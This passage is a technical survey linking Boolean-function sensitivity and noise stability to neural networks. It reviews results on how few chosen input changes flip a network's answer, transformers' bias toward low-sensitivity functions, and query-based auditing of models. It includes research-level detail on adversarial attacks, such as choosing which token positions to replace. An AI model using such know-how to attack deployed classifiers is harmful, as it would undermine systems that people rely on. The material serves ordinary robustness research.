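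Assigning the features at random to $m$ groups and flipping one whole group turns a bound on average sensitivity into a bound on noise sensitivity. Each feature flips independently with probability $1/m$. Once the feature values and the groups are fixed, the output is a threshold function of degree at most $d$ in $m$ variables, which record whether each group is flipped. Dividing the bound on this function's average sensitivity by $m$ gives $\mathrm{NS}_{1/m}[f]\le 2m^{-1/2^d}$, the noise sensitivity bound mentioned earlier.

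These bounds also lead to algorithms that learn from noisy labels and come within $\varepsilon$ of the accuracy of the best threshold function. The running time is $n^{O(1/\varepsilon^4)}$ for linear classifiers and $n^{O(1/\varepsilon^8)}$ for degree-2 classifiers. Both are polynomial in $n$ for fixed $\varepsilon$ but enormous in practice.

### Accurate on average, wrong nearby

Low-degree learning controls the average squared difference between $f$ and $g$. Against an adversary, the learner would have to control the average of the largest squared difference within $r$ flips of each input. Gourdeau points out that the Fourier argument fails for this quantity. Parseval's identity computes an average over inputs, but it doesn't apply when the adversary can choose the worst point near each input.

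For $n$ fair bits, a classifier with ordinary error $\mu$ has a robust error of at most $(n+1)\mu$ against one flip, because each wrong input has $n$ neighbours. The bound is exact for a classifier on 127 features that is wrong only on the codewords of a Hamming code. It errs on 0.8% of inputs, but every input is at most one flip from an error. With 1,000 features, the ordinary error must be about 0.005% or lower for the bound to guarantee a robust error of at most 5%. For majority votes, the low-degree error bound can't certify that accuracy unless the learner estimates practically every coefficient.

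The bound on average sensitivity doesn't guarantee robustness either. With 10,000 features and degree 2, it allows an average of up to 2,000 pivotal features per input, and an adversary needs only one per input to change every output.

Low-degree structure is more useful when the adversary attacks the training data. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for learning from contaminated examples whenever low-degree polynomials approximate the target class, including when the inputs are fair bits. The guarantee is for accuracy on unaltered test inputs.

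A learner can protect test inputs by adding a smoothing step. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns a polynomial threshold function for real-valued inputs and then averages the function's answers over random perturbations, much as the noise operator does. Fixing the random choices in advance makes the final classifier deterministic. Few inputs are close to this classifier's decision boundary, so small changes rarely alter its answer.

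*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) smooths the polynomial before turning it into a classifier. For a class with complexity parameter $K\ge1$, the classifier's error is within $O(\varepsilon)$ of the best in the class, and a change of length $r$ can alter its output on at most an $O(Kr)$ fraction of inputs. The theorem requires $r\le1/K$, so it covers only changes of Euclidean length at most 1. This excludes flipping even one feature from −1 to +1, which is a change of length 2.

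## What do influence and sensitivity measurements show about neural networks?

Neural networks tend to compute functions whose output rarely changes when the input is changed at random. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, learn functions of lower average sensitivity than some older designs, and even networks with random weights are stable under random input changes. Networks with this stability can still be easy to attack. A network with random weights and 10,000 input bits typically gives the same output until thousands of random bits have been flipped, but about 13 well-chosen flips can be enough to change it.

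### Estimating influence in a trained network

An auditor can estimate a feature's influence by drawing inputs, running the network on each one before and after flipping the feature, and counting how often the answer changes. To estimate average sensitivity, the auditor flips one randomly chosen feature per input and multiplies the share of changed answers by the number of features, $n$.

The method needs only the network's outputs, but estimating small influences takes many queries. If a network has 256 features and an average sensitivity of 3, flipping a random feature changes the output 1.2% of the time, and estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 8,400 inputs. For a feature with influence 0.000014, which is $(\log n)/n$ when $n$ is one million features, the same relative precision takes about 7 million inputs.

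A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token has no opposite, so it cannot be flipped like a bit. To measure its influence, the auditor has to replace it with another token, and the result depends on which one. A random replacement usually turns the sentence into nonsense, so it tests how the network treats damaged text, while a plausible one tests how the network responds to a change of meaning. Images pose the same problem, since the auditor could change a pixel to a random level, to grey or to the average of its neighbours.

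Measuring influence with derivatives avoids having to choose a replacement token. A network turns each token into a list of real numbers, called an embedding. The geometric influence of a coordinate in this list is the average absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to that coordinate. One pass through the network gives the derivatives for all tokens. But a derivative describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change, and replacing a token is never a small change to its embedding.

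### Networks with random weights

*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) studies very wide networks with Gaussian weights that classify strings of $n$ bits. Its main results are for ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Flipping one input bit changes the output of such a network by only about $1/\sqrt n$ of its typical size.

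Random flips partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. De Palma and colleagues proved that the average number needed to change the answer grows in proportion to $n$, and their simulations put it at about $n/3$. For chosen flips, they found that the nearest string with a different answer is at an average distance of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\ln n}} .$$

The same formula holds for a linear classifier with Gaussian weights of variance $1/n$, which shows where it comes from. The output $z$ has a standard deviation of about 1, and flipping feature $i$ changes it by $2|w_i|$. An adversary flips the features with the largest weights in favour of the current answer. If it needs about $\sqrt n$ of them, up to logarithmic factors, their weights are about $\sqrt{(\ln n)/n}$, so it must flip about $\frac{|z|}2\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ features. The average of $|z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which gives the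 formula. In a majority vote, where all the weights are equal, the adversary must flip about $\sqrt{n/(2\pi)}$ features on average, so unequal weights reduce this number by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

| Input bits | Random flips to change a random network's answer | Chosen flips, random network | Chosen flips, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 260 | 4 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 3,300 | 13 | 40 |
| 1 million | 330,000 | 107 | 399 |

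Random networks are far more stable than Boolean functions chosen uniformly at random, whose answers change after one chosen bit flip or about two random ones. De Palma and colleagues call the networks simple because their answers stay the same under large changes to the input, but this holds only for random changes. An adversary needs fewer flips to change a random network's answer than to change a majority vote.

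In experiments on random networks with two hidden layers, the constant in front of $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ was 0.405, close to the predicted 0.399. The same scaling appeared in networks trained on MNIST digits, where correctly classified digits were farther than misclassified ones from the nearest input that the network classified differently. With some other activation functions, however, the constant can shrink exponentially as layers are added. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) later extended the distance guarantee to other measures of the size of a change to the input.

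When inputs are real numbers, the adversary can change every coordinate slightly. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that for any fixed non-zero input with $d$ coordinates, a small step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length of the step, relative to the input, is at most

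$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d}} ,$$

where $c$ depends only on the number of layers. The theorem covers networks of constant depth whose layers don't differ too much in width.

The proof shows that the network is almost linear near the input. If the input has length $\sqrt d$, the output is at most a constant, the gradient has at least constant length, and the gradient barely changes nearby, so a step of constant length is enough to change the classification. Flipping one bit from −1 to +1 is a step of length 2, but it changes only one coordinate, while the gradient is spread over all of them. An attack on bits therefore needs many flips, even though an attack on real numbers can be short.

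Bartlett and colleagues also show that a random network can be nearly constant when its number of layers grows polynomially with $d$, so an adversary can do little to change its output. They leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) considers an adversary who changes only a few coordinates of a real-valued input. It argues that in a network that separates $m$ classes, changing roughly $m$ coordinates should be enough to make the network output any chosen class, however deep the network is. This adversary has more freedom than one who can choose between only two values for each feature.

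### Why transformers learn functions of low sensitivity

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained transformers and LSTMs on bit strings with random labels. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. The functions that both networks learned became more sensitive during training, but once the networks fitted all the training data, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'. Sensitivity also rose during training on two collections of text labelled by sentiment.

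Transformers can represent parity, the most sensitive function, but they usually fail to learn it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain that the weights that compute a highly sensitive function are isolated. On long inputs, a tiny change to them tends to produce a function with much lower sensitivity, so training is unlikely to find them.

This account relies on average sensitivity, which does not show how the number of pivotal features varies across inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole sensitivity profile, which counts the inputs with no pivotal features, with one, with two, and so on.

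For all large enough $N$, a random transformer provably has, with probability 1, at least $N^{(D-1)/(2L)-5}$ inputs of length $N$ on which no single flip changes the answer, where $D$ is the network's width and $L$ is its number of layers. If the network must also answer with a fixed margin of confidence, almost no setting of the weights can compute a function with fewer such inputs when the inputs are long.

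| Function | Average sensitivity | Inputs that no single flip changes | Does the theorem rule it out for long inputs? | Did transformers learn it at moderate lengths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | $N$ | none | yes | no |
| First bit | 1 | none | yes | yes |
| Majority | order $\sqrt N$ | nearly all | no | yes |

The first-bit function has the lowest average sensitivity in the table, so a theory based on averages would predict it to be easy. The theorem rules it out for long inputs, but in experiments transformers learned it reliably at moderate lengths. The inputs can have to be very long before the theorem applies. With $D=128$ and $L=2$, the bound is $N^{26.75}$, which exceeds the total number of inputs until $N$ is above 200, so the bound can't hold for shorter strings.

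The theorem also assumes an idealised form of layer normalisation, the step that rescales the numbers inside the network. In practice, the divisor in this step includes a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that with any positive $\epsilon$, one flip changes the final output by at most order $1/N$, so on long enough inputs the only functions the network can compute with a fixed margin are constant. But the bound contains a factor of $(1+1/\sqrt\epsilon)^{2L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. With two layers and $\epsilon=0.00001$, a common setting, this factor is about 10 billion, so the bound may not rule out any functions at realistic input lengths.

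The theorem guarantees too few insensitive inputs to matter much to an adversary. If the bound applies, the same two-layer network with 1,000-bit inputs has at least about $10^{80}$ of them, out of $10^{301}$ possible inputs. In experiments with four ways of drawing the initial weights, randomly initialized transformers had far more insensitive inputs than the theorem guarantees, and a bias towards low sensitivity remained after training.

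### Replacing sensitivity with noise stability

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue that average sensitivity is a poor measure of simplicity for language models because it doesn't extend naturally to real-valued inputs and doesn't explain why so few tokens dominate the output. They measured geometric influence in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma-2-2B on sequences of 256 tokens, using derivatives with respect to the embeddings.

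Only five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they accounted for at least half of it. The first and last tokens consistently had the most influence, and no token had zero influence. Haris and colleagues contrast the small number of dominant tokens with a bound of 1,024 from Friedgut's junta theorem. The comparison is weak, because 1,024 is more than the number of tokens, and at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of any total. The first and last positions would be natural targets for an adversary who has to choose in advance which tokens to replace, although large derivatives don't guarantee that replacing those tokens changes the answer.

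Noise stability extends from bits to normally distributed inputs. The noisy copy of $X$ is $Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is independent noise, and the stability is the average of $f(X)f(Y)$. As with bits, high stability means that high-degree terms in the polynomial expansion of $f$ have little weight.

For all four models, noise stability bounded the weight of high-degree terms more tightly than average sensitivity did. The bound fell by a factor of about two for BERT, three for Gemma, six for GPT-2 and almost ten for RoBERTa. This supports the claim that these models respond mostly to single tokens and small combinations of them, at least under the distributions used for the estimates.

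Haris and colleagues also analysed a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on the others. In one idealised case with large embeddings, every token attends only to itself, so the layer is linear and the correlation between its clean and noisy outputs is proportional to $\rho$. With random weights, each token attends to one random token. Noise can change which one, and the correlation then falls further. No comparable formula describes a full network, because each layer alters the distribution the next one receives.

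Haris and colleagues then trained small transformers to be stable. At each step, their method replaces some tokens with random ones, compares the network's output probabilities on the original and altered text, and rewards agreement. On addition modulo 113, the sudden improvement on unseen examples came after about 3,300 iterations instead of 4,500. In a next-word task, a four-layer network reached 70% accuracy within 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000. That network was trained on only 1,000 examples with a vocabulary of 500 tokens, so the result may not carry over to ordinary language models. Haris and colleagues describe stable models as robust, but they didn't test them against an adversary.

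### When the simpler function is the wrong one

A preference for insensitive functions can make a network learn the wrong function. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a function $f$ to label clean bit strings, flipped each bit with probability $p$, and trained transformers on the noisy strings with the original labels. They then tested whether the transformers had learned $f$.

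The most accurate rule for labeling damaged strings is the sign of $T_{1-2p}f$, which is the classifier a defender builds by averaging $f$ over noisy copies. This rule can differ from $f$. Suppose $f$ is +1 when at least two of four bits are +1, and $p=0.32$. The best rule is then the OR of the four bits, which labels damaged strings correctly 70.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for $f$. But OR is wrong on a quarter of clean strings. Its average sensitivity is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for $f$.

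For parity and majorities of an odd number of bits, $f$ is itself a best rule, and transformers did well. Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level on majorities of three or five bits hidden among 20 to 50 bits. At modest noise levels, the median transformer beat the best LSTM. On the parity of four bits among 20, most runs of both architectures failed, but transformers succeeded more often.

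A random function of $n$ bits has average sensitivity $n/2$. Peters and colleagues show that for large $n$, the most accurate rule for noisy strings has average sensitivity of about $0.43n$ at 10% noise and $0.24n$ at 30%. They trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depended on at least five of ten bits. The networks came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but often failed on clean ones, and they did worse as the gap in sensitivity between the function and the best rule grew.

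This doesn't yet show that the preference for simplicity is responsible, since any learner that minimises its error on noisy data would choose the best noisy rule. Peters and colleagues looked for a function on which the two rules are almost equally accurate. Their function $f$ depends on eight bits and is +1 when exactly three or four of them are 1. At 20% noise, the best rule is +1 when two, three or four of the bits are 1. It is right on 62.4% of damaged strings, against 62.0% for $f$, but its average sensitivity is only 2.6, against 3.5 for $f$.

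Transformers moved towards the simpler rule, which is wrong on 11% of clean strings. LSTMs memorised the training data instead. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn $f$, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity. The experiment is good evidence that the preference itself can cause the failure, but it covers one hand-picked function. At noise rates below about 10%, $f$ was usually also the best rule, so the effect may be rare in data with few errors.

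### Does low average sensitivity protect against an adversary?

Average sensitivity limits the effect of random noise. We can treat the noise as flipping features one at a time. Feature $i$ flips with probability $p$, and its flip changes the output with probability $\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]$, so the output changes with probability at most $p\,\mathrm I[f]$. With an average sensitivity of 3, for example, 1% noise changes at most 3% of answers. Peters and colleagues use this bound to explain why transformers trained on clean data later tolerate noisy inputs.

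No such guarantee holds for chosen flips. The share of inputs on which some single flip changes the output is at most $\mathrm I[f]$. But for an exactly balanced function of fair bits, $\mathrm I[f]$ is at least 1, so this bound is trivial.

Average sensitivity on natural inputs can be below 1, and it then limits the fraction of those inputs on which a single flip can change the answer. If the average is 0.05 on real emails, a single flip can change the answer on at most 5% of them. Two flips may still change it on all of them. For example, if three features always agree in natural inputs and the classifier takes their majority, its sensitivity on those inputs is 0, but flipping any two of the three reverses every answer.

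Random sampling can also miss rare failures, as it can in the test for hard stability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 256-token text has about 12.8 million single-token replacements. If an auditor tries 10,000 of these at random and none changes the answer, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3,800 of the 12.8 million would change it.

Neither sensitivity nor robustness implies the other, but studies that measure both in the same models could show whether they are correlated in practice. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) found that lower sensitivity correlates with better robustness. Peters and colleagues describe that robustness as tolerance of noise at test time, and the bound above would lead one to expect this correlation. Haris and colleagues cite two papers that link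 a preference for simple functions to adversarial robustness, but simplicity can mean many things besides low average sensitivity. A direct test would measure average sensitivity and the size of the smallest successful attack on each model, and compare them across models of similar accuracy.

### The models tested so far

The largest model in these experiments is Gemma-2-2B, which has roughly two billion parameters. Haris and colleagues measured its influences and stability but did not attack it. The networks that researchers trained from scratch were much smaller. For example, the median transformer in the parity experiment of Peters and colleagues had 32,514 parameters.

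None of these studies measured a frontier model. Computing derivatives requires a model's weights, which companies seldom release for their strongest systems. But an outside auditor could estimate such a model's average sensitivity today using only queries, by replacing tokens and counting how often the answer changes. This would take several thousand pairs of queries for each kind of text and replacement.
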